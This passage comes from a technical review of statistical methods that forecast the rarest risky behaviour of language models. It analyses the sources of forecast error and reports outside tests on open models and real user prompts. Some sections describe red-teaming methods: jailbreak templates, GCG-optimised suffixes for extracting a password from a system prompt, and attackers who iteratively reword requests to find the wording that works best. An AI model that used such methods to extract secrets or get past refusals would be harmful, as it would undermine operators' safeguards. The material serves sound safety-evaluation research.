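Suppose, hypothetically, that one Sonnet query in 1,000 reaches p = 0.0001 and one Haiku query in 1,000 reaches only 0.00002. The slopes are −5 for Sonnet and −6 for Haiku, so risk climbs faster with scale for Sonnet. If the budget pays for 50,000 Haiku queries or 5,000 Sonnet queries, the forecasts for the riskiest query are 0.0036 for Haiku and 0.0013 for Sonnet. Haiku is the better choice even though its queries are less risky and their risk climbs more slowly. Sonnet would overtake it only at budgets above about eight million Haiku queries. Jones and colleagues show a real case in which the forecasts correctly favoured running ten times as many queries on Haiku.

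The forecasts picked the better writer in 63% of 223 settings. Always choosing the writer that won more often would have been right in 54%, or about 20 fewer settings, and a coin toss in 50%. The settings are not independent tests, because many of them must reuse the same queries. The budget covers at least m Sonnet queries in only 123 combinations of m, n and c, and the paper does not explain how the total reached 223.

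In many settings the two writers' best queries were about equally risky, so a wrong choice made little difference. When the outcomes differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts led to the right choice 79% of the time. Jones and colleagues do not report how many settings this figure covers, or how often a constant choice would have been right in them, so the 79% cannot be compared directly with the 54%. A factor of 100 may also be unimportant when both probabilities are tiny.

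The experiment also leaves the cost of the initial test queries out of the budget. With m = 1,000 and c = 10, the Sonnet test queries cost as much as 10,000 Haiku queries, which is the entire smallest budget. Forecasting therefore makes sense only when the budget is much larger than the cost of the test.

As in the misuse test, the forecasts tended to be too high, and Jones and colleagues found that the excess grew with the length of the extrapolation. This probably favours Haiku, the cheaper writer. With m = 1,000, n = 90,000 and c = 10, Haiku's forecast extends 90-fold beyond the evaluation set and Sonnet's only ninefold, so Haiku's is likely to be inflated more. A red-teamer could make both extrapolations 90-fold by testing 1,000 Haiku queries and 100 Sonnet queries, which cost the same. But Sonnet's forecast would then be based on a smaller evaluation set, which made forecasts less accurate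 in the misuse test.

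## Why the forecasts miss

The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts were too high about two thirds of the time for fixed sentences in the misuse test, and about three quarters of the time for misaligned choices. But they were too low for all eleven open models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested on real users' prompts. To explain how one method can err in both directions, the researchers split its error into one term that comes from the method itself and others that depend on the model and the queries. Their analysis covers forecasts of worst-query risk, not of behaviour frequency or aggregate risk.

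### The terms of the error

The formula uses the depth of a score, defined as −log S, where S is the share of queries that score higher. A score that one query in 1,000 exceeds has a depth of 6.9, and a score that one in 100,000 exceeds has a depth of 11.5. Write q(y) for the score at depth y. If the method's assumption held exactly, q would be a straight line that rises by −1/a per unit of depth, where a is the slope of the fitted line. Schwarzer and Niekum allow q to bend, and show that

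forecast − outcome = T + C − G + remainder.

The forecast is Q_ψ(n), the score that the fitted line gives for one query in n, and the outcome is the highest elicitation score among the n deployment queries. A positive difference is an over-prediction. The other symbols have these meanings:

- T, the rank term, equals q′ · ξ. Here q′ is the slope of q at depth log m, which is roughly the depth of the highest evaluation score, and ξ is a random number. Its distribution depends on k, the ratio n/m and the rule for estimating survival, and is the same for every model.
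- C, the curvature term, is proportional to −q″, where q″ measures how sharply q bends at depth log m.
- G, the occupancy term, matters when the deployment set contains a rare kind of query that the evaluation set lacks. It is the amount by which the highest score of that kind exceeds the highest score among all other deployment queries, or zero if it doesn't.

If the tail bends more and more gently with depth, as exponential and log-normal tails do, the remainder becomes negligible next to q′ as the number of test queries m grows. For power laws and bounded distributions, the remainder stays about as large as the rank term no matter how many queries the developer tests.

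Because T scales with q′, the same bad luck produces a larger error on tails with a larger q′. In the earlier worked example, a line with slope a = −2 has q′ = 0.5 and one with a = −8 has q′ = 0.125, so the first line's error in ψ is four times as large for the same ξ.

### Why ten points on a straight tail give a high forecast

Even when the scores follow a straight tail, the ten highest are a random sample, so a line through them will be somewhat off. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the size of this error for their password game, in which m = 44 and n = 891. On a straight tail, multiplying the number of queries by e (about 2.7) raises the expected highest score by q′. Measured in units of q′, the error is a random number ξ with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 3.1. An error of one standard deviation is therefore like forecasting for a deployment about 20 times too large or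 too small. About a sixth of the variance comes from which queries happen to be in the deployment set, and no forecast can remove that part.

The mean is 1.0, so the forecasts are too high on average. The average forecast for 891 queries equals the highest score expected among about 2,400 queries, or about 2.7 times as many.

One cause is the survival estimate i/(m + 1). It is right on average for the share of queries above the i-th highest score, but the method fits its line to the logarithm of that share. Suppose the true share above the top score is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.0019. The average share is 0.001, which has a depth (negative natural logarithm) of 6.9, but the two possible shares have depths of 9.2 and 6.3, which average 7.7. The top score therefore lies deeper in the tail, on average, than the method places it, by 0.58 when m is large. The gap is 0.27 for the second-highest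 score and 0.05 for the tenth.

The ten scores span 2.83 units of depth on average, but the method spreads them over 2.30. The fitted line covers the same rise in ψ over a shorter distance, so it is too steep and overshoots when the forecaster extends it.

The direction of the regression adds to the bias. The method regresses log S on ψ, but regressing ψ on log S would give a line through the same central point with a gentler slope. The gentler slope equals the steeper one times the squared correlation of the ten points, so if the squared correlation is 0.9, the method's line climbs 11% faster. Real scores never lie exactly on a line, so the method's forecast is always the higher of the two beyond the evaluation set.

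In the password game, the survival estimates add 1.08 to the mean of ξ and the regression direction adds 0.50. A third effect subtracts 0.58, because the method evaluates its line at depth log n, and the highest of n queries lies deeper on average.

The bias grows with the length of the extrapolation. For ten points and a large evaluation set, it is about 0.32 · log(n/m) + 0.06. When n/m = 100, the average forecast would be right for a deployment 4.6 times the actual size, and when n/m = 1,000, for one nearly ten times the actual size. If the tail is straight with the worked example's slope of −2, forecasting from 1,000 test queries to 100,000 deployment queries gives an average score corresponding to p = 0.72, while the average actual highest score corresponds to p = 0.50.

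This bias probably accounts for part of the over-prediction in the 2025 experiments. For ten points, it is positive at every deployment size larger than the test, which matches the direction of the error. It would explain why the excess grew with the length of the forecast in Jones and colleagues' red-teaming experiment. It is also consistent with the results for misaligned choices, where the share of forecasts that were too low fell from 27% to 17% as the deployment grew from 10,000 to 90,000 system prompts.

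The connection is an inference, however, because neither paper measured how much of that over-prediction came from the rank term. A tail that bends downwards would also make forecasts overshoot more the further they extrapolate. Refitting the 2025 scores with unbiased survival estimates would help separate the two explanations.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, the ICML 2026 version of the work, describes the bias towards over-prediction as favouring safety. In the longer version, Schwarzer and Niekum caution against relying on this bias as a safety margin, because its size depends on k, on n/m and on the shape of the tail. The bias is also an average, and with a standard deviation three times the mean, many individual forecasts on a straight tail will still be too low.

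### Tails that bend

The table shows straight-line extrapolations for five textbook distributions. In each row, the line passes through the values that one draw in 100 and one draw in 1,000 exceed, roughly the range of the ten points when m = 1,000, and continues to one in 100,000. The table uses exact population values, so it contains no sampling noise.

| Distribution | One in 100 | One in 1,000 | Line at one in 100,000 | True value | Line is |
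|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1.017 | 0.99999 | too high |
| Normal | 2.33 | 3.09 | 4.62 | 4.26 | too high |
| Exponential | 4.6 | 6.9 | 11.5 | 11.5 | exact |
| Log-normal | 10.2 | 22.0 | 45 | 71 | too low |
| Power law, S(x) = 1/x | 100 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 100,000 | too low |

The line over-predicts when the tail is lighter than exponential and under-predicts when it is heavier. For the uniform distribution, it predicts a value that the distribution cannot produce.

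The normal and log-normal distributions both have a Gumbel limit, yet the line forecasts too high for one and too low for the other. So even if a developer established that a model's scores belong to the Gumbel family, as Jones and colleagues assume, they still wouldn't know whether the forecast was likely to be too high or too low.

Curvature also matters more as forecasts reach further. Going from a hundredfold to a millionfold extrapolation roughly triples the bias of the rank term, but it increases the curvature error about sevenfold if the tail keeps the same bend. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts of worst-query risk against held-out queries only up to a 900-fold extrapolation, so a bend too slight to notice there could dominate the error in a forecast for billions of queries.

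The two errors can also cancel. On a moderately heavy tail, the rank term raises the forecast while the curvature lowers it, so the forecast may look accurate at one deployment size and fail at another.

The curvature of a tail is hard to estimate from the scores. Schwarzer and Niekum tried to estimate the curvature term for several scores, using hundreds of thousands of real chat prompts. For one of them, the length of the reply, the estimate changed from −4.7q′ to +2.5q′ when they widened the range of scores used. A developer with an evaluation set of 1,000 queries has far less data.

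### Scores that level off beyond the test

The formula describes the tail by its slope and bend at depth log m, so it misses changes that occur only at greater depths. Suppose m = 5,000 and n = 50,000. The ten highest evaluation scores cover depths from about 6.2 to 8.5, and the highest deployment score lies at a depth of about 11. If scores stop rising at a depth of 9, beyond the evaluation scores, the ten points can still lie on a straight line, and extending that line to a depth of 11 will give a forecast that is too high.

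Schwarzer and Niekum call this reverse occupancy. They measured it on the uniform distribution, which has a hard ceiling, and found that the average forecast at these sample sizes was about 12q′ too high, whereas the rank term alone would have made it 0.8q′ too high. They suspect that three of the four scores they examined on real prompts level off in this way, but their repeat measurements at other test sizes were too erratic to confirm it.

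The cap on exact sentences described earlier would have this effect. If no query can push p above 0.1, the worked example's forecast of 0.40 for 100,000 queries is at least four times too high. The lake comparison that Jones and colleagues use to explain the method to general readers has the same weakness. In summer, a deep lake gets colder with depth and then levels off near 4 °C, so a line through shallow readings would eventually predict ice at the bottom.

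### Kinds of query too rare for the test

The occupancy term covers the opposite case, in which deployment scores jump above the line. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of an unusual kind, such as a request in an obscure cipher, and the model is far more likely to misbehave on it. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing none of that kind (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). A deployment set of 100,000 contains about ten on average, and has about a one in 22,000 chance of containing none.

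In general, if the kind makes up a share ε of all queries, the probability that the test misses it and the deployment includes it is

(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^n].

This is close to 1 whenever εm is much less than 1 and εn is well above 1. When the deployment is much larger than the test, a wide range of ε meets both conditions.

In the worked example, the safest-looking tail has a slope of −8 and a forecast of 0.006 for 100,000 queries. If every cipher query has p = 0.9 and the test misses them, the forecast stays at about 0.006, but the riskiest deployment query has p = 0.9. The error in ψ is about 3.9, or about 31q′, compared with a mean of about 1.5q′ for the rank term at this ratio of n to m.

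If the test happens to include one cipher query, that query's score is so far above the other nine that the line through all ten climbs steeply, and the forecast for 100,000 queries exceeds 0.99999. That is too high, but the developer has at least seen the dangerous query. Schwarzer and Niekum note that forecasts can vary greatly when a test is expected to contain about one rare query, since a single extra one moves the line.

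The developer would need about 30,000 test queries to have a 95% chance of including at least one cipher query. The line would describe the tail of the cipher queries only if all of the top ten scores came from them. That would take more than 100,000 test queries, by which point the test would be as large as the deployment.

A more sophisticated forecasting method cannot fix this if it uses the same scores. Suppose two models behave identically on ordinary queries, but one refuses every cipher query and the other complies with nine in ten. In the 90% of tests that contain no cipher query, the scores do not distinguish the two models, so any method that uses only those scores will give them the same forecasts. If the forecast is right for the first model, it is about 150 times too low for the second.

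Schwarzer and Niekum go through the obvious repairs and find that each fails for this reason:

- Fitting the line to more than ten scores only adds more ordinary queries.
- A generalised Pareto distribution, a tail model that can bend either way, takes its bend from the ordinary queries too.
- A developer could measure how far past forecasts fell short and add the average shortfall to new ones. This helps only if the missing kind is about equally dangerous each time, because the forecast carries no information about how large the gap is.

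Information about a rare kind of query has to come from outside the sampled scores. For example, a tester might suspect that queries written in cipher are a problem and write some on purpose. A rare kind that nobody has thought of would still go untested.

### When deployment queries come from a different source

So far the evaluation and deployment queries have come from one distribution, as Jones and colleagues assume. If the sources differ, the error gains another term, which is the score that one query in n exceeds in the evaluation source minus the corresponding score in deployment. When high scores are more common in deployment, this term is negative and the forecast is too low. In the extreme case, the evaluation source contains no queries of some rare kind. The test in the cipher example would then miss the cipher queries every time instead of 90% of the time.

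Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the two sources can look alike on two common measures of similarity and still have such a problem. The measures are the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reflects how easily a sample reveals which distribution it came from, and the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For any gap D, however large, and any tolerance, however small, they construct two distributions that differ by less than the tolerance on both measures. Yet at a large enough n, the score that one deployment query in n exceeds is at least D higher than the corresponding evaluation score.

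In this construction, evaluation scores follow an exponential distribution. Deployment scores follow the same distribution, except that a fraction 2/n of the queries have log n + D added to their scores. With n = 1,000,000 and D = 10, this raises the scores of two deployment queries in a million, and both measures of difference between the distributions are below 0.00005. One evaluation query in a million scores above 13.8, but the corresponding threshold for deployment queries is at least 23.8. If the developer compared 10,000 queries from each source, the deployment sample would have a 98% chance of containing none of the unusual queries.

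The researchers note that their result doesn't rule out a forecast that is deliberately very cautious, and doesn't show that every method fails at a given deployment size.

If high scores are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in evaluation, a developer can allow for the shift by forecasting for ρn queries instead of n. With ρ = 10, the worked example's forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 0.40 to 0.75. A value for ρ is hard to establish because it has to hold for queries rarer than any the developer has sampled.

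### Attackers who learn, and the reply to the shift problem

Attackers make the shift worse because they choose each query after seeing the response to the last. Someone who tries 25 wordings and keeps the one that works best is no longer drawing at random. The model-written rewordings in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* show how much such a choice can raise p, even though they were not meant to get around refusals. An attacker who repeats the process, starting each round from the last success, could find queries that a random sample of any practical size would never include. The number of queries n is then a poor guide to the risk, since a hundred attempts by a patient attacker may find a worse query than a million random ones.

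Jones and colleagues leave robustness to shift for further work and acknowledge that the small trials they recommend do not capture changes over time. They also suggest forecasting while the model is in use, so that a developer could refit the line as traffic arrives and notice when the queries change.

Continuous refitting would also shorten the extrapolation as the number of scored queries grows. A trial before release reduces the other errors less. A set of 1,000 real queries comes from the right source, but it still has a 90% chance of missing a kind of query that makes up one in 10,000. And because users try new things as models improve, a sample of last year's traffic may omit the uses that matter most.

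Developers can also search for failures directly, by optimising prompts to produce the behaviour or fine-tuning the model to show it. Jones and colleagues say such a search may find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, or miss real ones because it looks in the wrong place or gets stuck. They suggest weighing it against forecasting, because the two approaches rely on different assumptions. A search seems to imitate adaptive attackers more closely than a forecast does.

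### Other criticism of the assumptions

No peer reviews of the 2025 paper appear to be public, so the published criticism comes mainly from later researchers. Pernice and Aranguri suggested in a forum post that the pattern may come more from the mix of prompts than from the model. The post has no reply from Jones and colleagues. The red-teaming experiment gives the suggestion some support. In the example that Jones and colleagues plotted, the risk rose faster with scale when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the queries than when Claude 3.5 Haiku did, so the slope depended on the query writer.

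Schwarzer and Niekum instead argue that the shape of the tail is a property of the model once the source of queries and the score are fixed, and they changed that shape by training the model. The two views are compatible, since each holds one factor constant and varies the other.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* criticizes the use of hand-written target sentences, but that criticism applies less to the experiment where Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

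The formula leaves out sampling error. Schwarzer and Niekum derive their terms for continuous scores without ties, but estimates from 100 answers per query can take only 101 values, so the top ten often tie. Selecting the highest estimates also inflates them, which raises the forecast further, on top of the effect of the rank term.

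## Tests by other researchers on open models and real user prompts

We can't tell from decomposing the error whether forecasts on real queries will usually be too high or too low. Jones and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, on queries that other models had written. Most of the outside evidence comes from Schwarzer and Niekum, who ran the Gumbel-tail method on open models, partly with prompts from real users.

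### Toxic prompts that people sent to ChatGPT

WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. Schwarzer and Niekum ran the 85,601 distinct English prompts labeled toxic in the dataset through eleven open models, six from the Qwen3 family and five from Gemma 3. For each prompt they calculated the probability p that the model's reply would open with an offensive word. They used only words from a public blocklist that the model can write as a single token, so one forward pass gives p.

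For each model, they drew a random evaluation set of 44 prompts and used it to forecast the highest p in a larger random deployment set. They repeated this 200 times at each of several deployment sizes. The table gives the median shortfall at the size where each model's forecasts were worst. A value of 8 means the riskiest deployment prompt had eight times the forecast probability.

| Qwen3 model | Outcome ÷ forecast | Gemma 3 model | Outcome ÷ forecast |
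|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 | 270M | 55 |
| 1.7B | 46 | 1B | 5 |
| 4B | 26 | 4B | 34 |
| 8B | 26 | 12B | 160 |
| 14B | 28 | 27B | 246 |
| 32B | 19 | – | – |

All eleven models had at least one deployment size at which the median forecast was too low. The shortfall neither grew nor shrank steadily with model size in either family. The median shortfall across the eleven models was a factor of 28. The average miss in the misuse test was larger, a factor of nearly 50, but those forecasts were usually too high.

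Because the test uses each model's worst deployment size, the method looks worse than it would at a size fixed in advance, and the factors do not compare the models at a common size. The 200 draws also come from one pool of prompts. If the deployment set is a large part of that pool, nearly every draw contains the same few riskiest prompts, so the median may depend on those few.

The evaluation sets were very small. Ten scores out of 44 are the riskiest 22%, so the line describes prompts with frequencies between one in 4.5 and one in 45. By comparison, the smallest evaluation set in the misuse test had 100 queries.

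The behaviour measured is also narrow, since only an offensive word at the start of a reply counts. A reply can open with such a word because the user asked for a translation of it, and a reply that turns abusive in its second sentence is missed. The prompts were written for ChatGPT, and users of another product may ask for different things. OpenAI's researchers have tried predicting a model's conduct by replaying past conversations, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes WildChat as an informative but substantially weaker public proxy for misbehaviour in deployment.

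Schwarzer and Niekum also measured how far individual forecasts missed, in either direction, when they used 44 prompts to forecast 891. They divided a broader set of 121,097 toxic or flagged prompts into groups of 1,870. The root-mean-square error was 1.1 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 12) for Qwen3-0.6B, 2.1 (about 110) for the 1.7B model, 2.6 (about 420) for 4B and 1.9 (about 90) for 8B.

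### The same prompts with larger evaluation sets

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the average forecast error changed with more evaluation prompts. They tested 1,000, 5,000 and 25,000 evaluation prompts, with ten times as many deployment prompts in each case. They used five scores on WildChat conversations: the offensive-word score for Qwen3-0.6B, the length of the reply, a classifier's toxicity rating, and two measures of how badly Qwen3-0.6B predicted the text of the reply.

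To compare scores with different scales, they divided each error by q′, the tail's slope near the highest evaluation score. An error of +1 means the forecast would have been about right for a deployment e (about 2.7) times as large, and an error of −1 means it would have been about right for one 1/e times as large.

| Score | m = 1,000 | m = 5,000 | m = 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive first word | −2.53 | +0.35 | +3.38 |
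| Toxicity rating | +1.09 | +2.46 | +0.95 |
| Reply length | +0.58 | +1.85 | +0.99 |
| Prediction error per token | +1.71 | +0.83 | +0.60 |
| Total prediction error | +1.32 | −0.66 | −2.14 |

With m = 5,000 evaluation prompts, four of the five average forecasts were too high. For the offensive-word score, the direction of the error depended on the size of the test. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, the forecast for a deployment of 10,000 prompts was too low and would have been right for about 800. With 25,000, the forecast for 250,000 was too high and would have been right for about seven million. Forecasts of the total prediction error instead went from too high to too low as the test grew.

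Part of the +3.38 is an artefact of the sampling. The researchers drew the 250,000 deployment prompts with replacement from a pool of 121,097, so the deployment set could not contain a prompt riskier than the riskiest in the pool. If the tail were straight, this limit would add a little under one unit to the error, which leaves most of the change unexplained. A tail that climbs steeply among moderately rare prompts and levels off among the rarest would produce the rest, and would also fit the low forecasts from 44 prompts.

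A developer therefore cannot check the method at one size and assume that it will err in the same direction at another.

### A game built to hide the strongest attacks

When a forecast misses on real prompts, it is hard to tell why. Schwarzer and Niekum also built a test in which they controlled the cause of the misses. It was the password game described earlier, in which each user prompt is an attempt to extract a secret word from the system prompt.

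Each of the 40 passwords had 1,870 prompts. Four families of moderately strong jailbreak templates supplied 466 prompts each. The other six prompts each ended in 24 tokens that the researchers had optimised with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to make a chosen output more likely. The researchers kept half of the prompts for testing, which left 935 per password, including three optimised ones. A random evaluation set of 44 has an 87% chance of containing none of the three, while the deployment set of 891 almost always contains at least one.

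Forecasts for the untrained Qwen3-0.6B had a root-mean-square error of about 1.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of 57. The error for the larger Qwen3-8B was about a factor of 12, smaller only because that model leaked the secret so readily. Its riskiest prompt had a leak probability of at least 0.99 in 16 of 21 tests, and evaluation sets often already contained prompts that leaked the secret nearly every time, so the forecasts required little extrapolation.

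To make leaks rare again, the researchers wrote a stricter system prompt with three examples and instructions to treat every user as untrusted and answer any extraction attempt with a fixed refusal. They also generated new optimised attacks against this prompt and removed one family of templates that tended to leak despite it. On this hardened version, the untrained forecasts were off by four to six orders of magnitude on average at all four model sizes, from 0.6B to 8B.

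In the 0.6B, 4B and 8B models, the riskiest prompt usually leaked the password almost every time, so large errors could only be under-predictions. In one test of the 0.6B model, the riskiest prompt had a leak probability of 0.38 and the forecast was about 3 in 100 billion. That error was worse than those in 199 of 200 random splits of the same prompts, but the root-mean-square error over the splits was still 5.3 orders of magnitude. Assuming that some prompt would always leak the password would have given an average error of about a tenth of an order of magnitude for the 0.6B and 4B models.

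A second experiment violated the method's assumption that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same source. All 44 evaluation prompts came from the mildest family, where no prompt had a leak probability above 0.007. The deployment set held 887 prompts from the other three families and four optimised ones. Qwen3-0.6B's forecast was too low in 67 of 70 tests, and the root-mean-square error rose from a factor of 57 to about 5,000. The tests are not independent, because they reuse the same 40 passwords.

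Schwarzer and Niekum also applied the method outside language models, which they believe nobody had done before. They trained an agent to cross an 8×8 grid to a goal, and scored each layout by how far the agent fell short of the best possible result. About one layout in 650 was full of traps. An evaluation set of 96 layouts has an 86% chance of containing no trap-filled layouts, while a deployment set of 1,920 contains about three on average. When they instead scored layouts by the agent's negative return, the forecast for the worst layout had a root-mean-square error of 3.7 points, in a game where reaching the goal earns one point and hitting a trap loses one.

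These tests measure how large the error can be when an evaluation set misses a dangerous kind of input. They do not measure how often that happens, because the researchers made the attacks and traps rare enough that the evaluation set would usually miss them. The researchers defend this choice by pointing out that real prompts span many topics and that harmful ones tend to cluster by type of attack. The WildChat results are consistent with that argument, but a curved tail could also make forecasts too low.

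### New wordings of familiar requests

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* includes a forecast for unseen queries that resembles a second replication. Angell and colleagues pooled the 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests described earlier and split them at random, with 30% (about 2,300) for evaluation and 70% (about 5,400) for deployment. They used the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − S(τ))^n, to predict the chance that the riskiest of n new queries would exceed a threshold τ. They estimated S(τ) as the share of evaluation queries with an estimated elicitation probability above τ. The predictions closely matched the deployment set at different thresholds, though the researchers show this in a plot and give no error figure.

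The paper introduces the experiment with extreme value theory, but Angell and colleagues state in an appendix that they do not rely on its limiting distributions. They used the evaluation probabilities directly, without fitting a tail. For any threshold above the highest evaluation estimate, S(τ) is 0, so the formula gives a chance of zero. Yet in a random 30/70 split, the riskiest query lands in the deployment set 70% of the time. The formula therefore works only for risks no higher than those in the evaluation set.

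The task was also easier than the word "unseen" suggests. The deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set, whereas Jones and colleagues extrapolated up to 900-fold. Almost every deployment query was a new wording of a request that the evaluation set also contained, because each request had 25 rewordings and the chance that all of them landed in the deployment set was about one in 7,500.

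The experiment does provide better input for the Gumbel-tail method, since its probabilities cover any answer that a grader judges harmful. Angell and colleagues suggest using such estimates this way, and Parulekar and Liu make a similar suggestion about their own estimator. Neither group reports having tried it.

### Related tests of tail shape

Other papers from 2026 test related ideas. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) had four open models complete 30,000 prompts each, rated the completions with a toxicity classifier, and estimated the shape parameter of each tail. This parameter is positive for power laws, zero for exponential tails and negative for tails with an upper limit. On the classifier's raw probabilities, the estimates were between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, the estimates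 for the top 1% fell to between −0.18 and 0, and the fit improved.

This gives some independent support for assuming a Gumbel limit, but for a different quantity, because the classifier rates one completion per prompt and does not measure how likely the model is to write a toxic one. The scale is also different. Where p is small, a tail that is straight in log-odds bends upwards in ψ, so a line fitted to ψ would forecast too low.

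Zhou also showed that small samples can give misleading estimates of the shape parameter. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the parameter by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. By Zhou's calculation, detecting a difference of 0.1 between the shape parameters of two tails takes about 1,570 scores above the threshold for each.

The same formula gives a standard error of about 0.3 for ten scores, which is enough to change a forecast substantially. Over a hundredfold extrapolation, an exponential tail rises 4.6 units, while a tail with a shape of 0.3 rises 9.9 and one with a shape of −0.3 rises 2.5. Evaluation sets of 1,000 queries or fewer are therefore too small for the test of tail families that Jones and colleagues proposed.

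*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) extrapolates over the severity of errors instead of the number of queries. It uses the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which the logarithm of the number of earthquakes falls in a straight line as magnitude rises. The researchers fitted that line to the mistakes of 21 open models on easy questions and used it to predict how many catastrophic mistakes the models would make on hard ones. The predictions were too low for 17 models and within a factor of 1.5 for the other four, and they ranked the models somewhat better than chance. The slopes were similar on easy and hard questions, but the models made more errors at every severity level on the hard ones, and the easy questions gave no way to predict this increase. The failure resembles the password game's shift test, where the evaluation prompts were milder than those in deployment.

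*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 method as motivation but estimates the probability of rare behaviour by sampling in stages, each concentrated on more extreme cases than the last. The researchers studied excessively long and repetitive answers, using artificial prompts generated from another model's vocabulary. For the same model under test, the estimated probabilities varied substantially depending on which other model supplied the vocabulary. This is further evidence that the tail depends on the source of prompts as well as on the model.

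### Where the conditions differed

The table sets the two forecasting experiments of 2025 beside the outside tests of the same method.

| Test | m | n | Source of queries | Behaviour | Forecasts too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, misuse | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | One instruction per question, run 100,000 times | One fixed sentence | 34% |
| Jones and colleagues, misaligned choices | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | System prompts from one set of templates | Letter of the misaligned option | 24% |
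| Schwarzer and Niekum, WildChat | 44 | Several sizes | Real users' toxic prompts | Offensive first word | Median too low for all 11 models at some size |
| Schwarzer and Niekum, shifted password game | 44 | 891 | Mild templates, then stronger attacks | Password as first word | 67 of 70 |

The percentages in the first two rows are shares of individual forecasts across all deployment sizes, while the WildChat row counts models, each at its worst deployment size. Comparing "a third" with "all eleven" therefore overstates the difference.

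The size of the evaluation set explains some of the disagreement, since ten scores out of 44 barely reach the tail, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. With 1,000 evaluation prompts and 10,000 deployment prompts, a combination that Jones and colleagues also used, the average forecast for the offensive-word score was still well below the outcome, though that result covers only Qwen3-0.6B.

The source of the queries is a more likely explanation. Unlike the narrow query sets of the misuse test, WildChat mixes insults, erotic fiction, jailbreaks and much else, and a type of prompt that appears once in several thousand may include the riskiest query. The behaviour being tested could add to this effect, because some users may order the model to reply with a particular swear word, which would make p far higher than for ordinary hostile prompts. Reading the riskiest WildChat prompts would be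 an easy way to check.

Differences between the models are harder to assess. Jones and colleagues used Claude models, and Schwarzer and Niekum used much smaller open models with different safety training. The lack of a trend from 270 million to 32 billion parameters suggests that size alone does not explain the difference in results, but it is not evidence about the effect of training. A cleaner comparison would use the same prompts and scoring rule for both kinds of model, with evaluation sets of at least 1,000 prompts. Anthropic could run it on its own models. Outside researchers could at least extend the open-model half, because Schwarzer and Niekum have released their code and WildChat's toxic conversations are available on request.

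## Reducing the error by changing the forecast or the model

A developer can try to reduce these errors by changing how the forecast uses the test scores, or by training the model so that its scores are easier to extrapolate. Changing the forecast takes almost no extra work and can reduce the rank and curvature terms of the error. But the new forecast still uses the same test scores, so it cannot correct for a kind of query missing from the test set.

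### Removing the average bias

On a straight tail the forecasts are too high on average, partly because the method treats the highest scores as more common than they usually are. Schwarzer and Niekum derived two corrections that remove this bias exactly for a given k.

One method changes the survival estimates by giving the i-th highest of m scores its average depth, 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/m, where depth is −log S. With m = 1,000, the estimated share of queries that exceed the highest score changes from 1 in 1,001 to about 1 in 1,780, and the share that exceed the tenth highest changes from 1 in 100 to 1 in 105. For k = 10, the developer then increases the spacing between the ten depths by 8.7%, which offsets the effect of the regression's direction. The developer reads the forecast from the line at the average depth of the highest of n scores, about log n + 0.58.

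The other correction keeps the old survival estimates but reads the line at a smaller number of queries. In the password game, that number is about 420 instead of 891. By the same formula, a developer extrapolating from 1,000 queries to 100,000 would read the line at about 31,000. In the worked example with a slope of −2, this lowers the forecast from 0.40 to 0.19.

Most of the noise remains after either correction. In the password game, the rank term's root-mean-square size falls from 3.2q′ to about 2.7q′, and no forecast that shifts and scales with the ten scores could get it below about 2.3q′. Schwarzer and Niekum derived the corrections after running their experiments, so they have no results for the corrections on language-model scores.

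Removing an upward bias also makes more forecasts too low. On the toxic WildChat prompts, forecasts from 44 prompts were already too low, and either correction would have made them worse. Schwarzer and Niekum respond that a developer who wants a safety margin can add one to an accurate forecast and will then know how large it is.

### More points, and tails that bend

Fitting the line to more than ten scores reduces the noise. If the tail is straight, the most precise unbiased forecast over a hundredfold extrapolation has an error with standard deviation 2.8q′ when fitted to ten scores and 1.6q′ when fitted to 100. Most of the remaining error comes from which queries happen to appear in deployment.

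A larger k also makes the line cover a wider stretch of the tail, which may curve. Schwarzer and Niekum varied k for two scores on WildChat conversations, extrapolating tenfold each time. For reply length, the average error stayed close to the error predicted for a straight tail, which changes sign near k = 80. The average error reached −1.5q′ at k = 500. For the model's prediction error per token, the average error rose from +1.1q′ at k = 10 to +6.7q′ at k = 500, and a forecast that high would have been right for a deployment nearly 800 times as large. A developer can check for this by making the forecast at several values of k. If the forecast drifts steadily as k grows, the tail is probably curved.

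A generalized Pareto fit estimates the curvature instead of assuming there is none. Among the scores above a high threshold, it describes the share that exceed the threshold by more than y as

(1 + sy/σ)^(−1/s),

where σ is a scale and s is the shape parameter described earlier, which is zero for the exponential tail that the straight line assumes. With the right s, the fit removes much of the curvature error, including the large under-predictions on power laws.

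The difficulty is estimating s. Zhou's pilot with 2,000 prompts left 100 scores above the threshold, and the 95% interval for one model's shape ran from 0.24 to 1.00. The fit still passed a standard goodness-of-fit test, so passing one gives little assurance that the shape is right.

### Calibration and intervals

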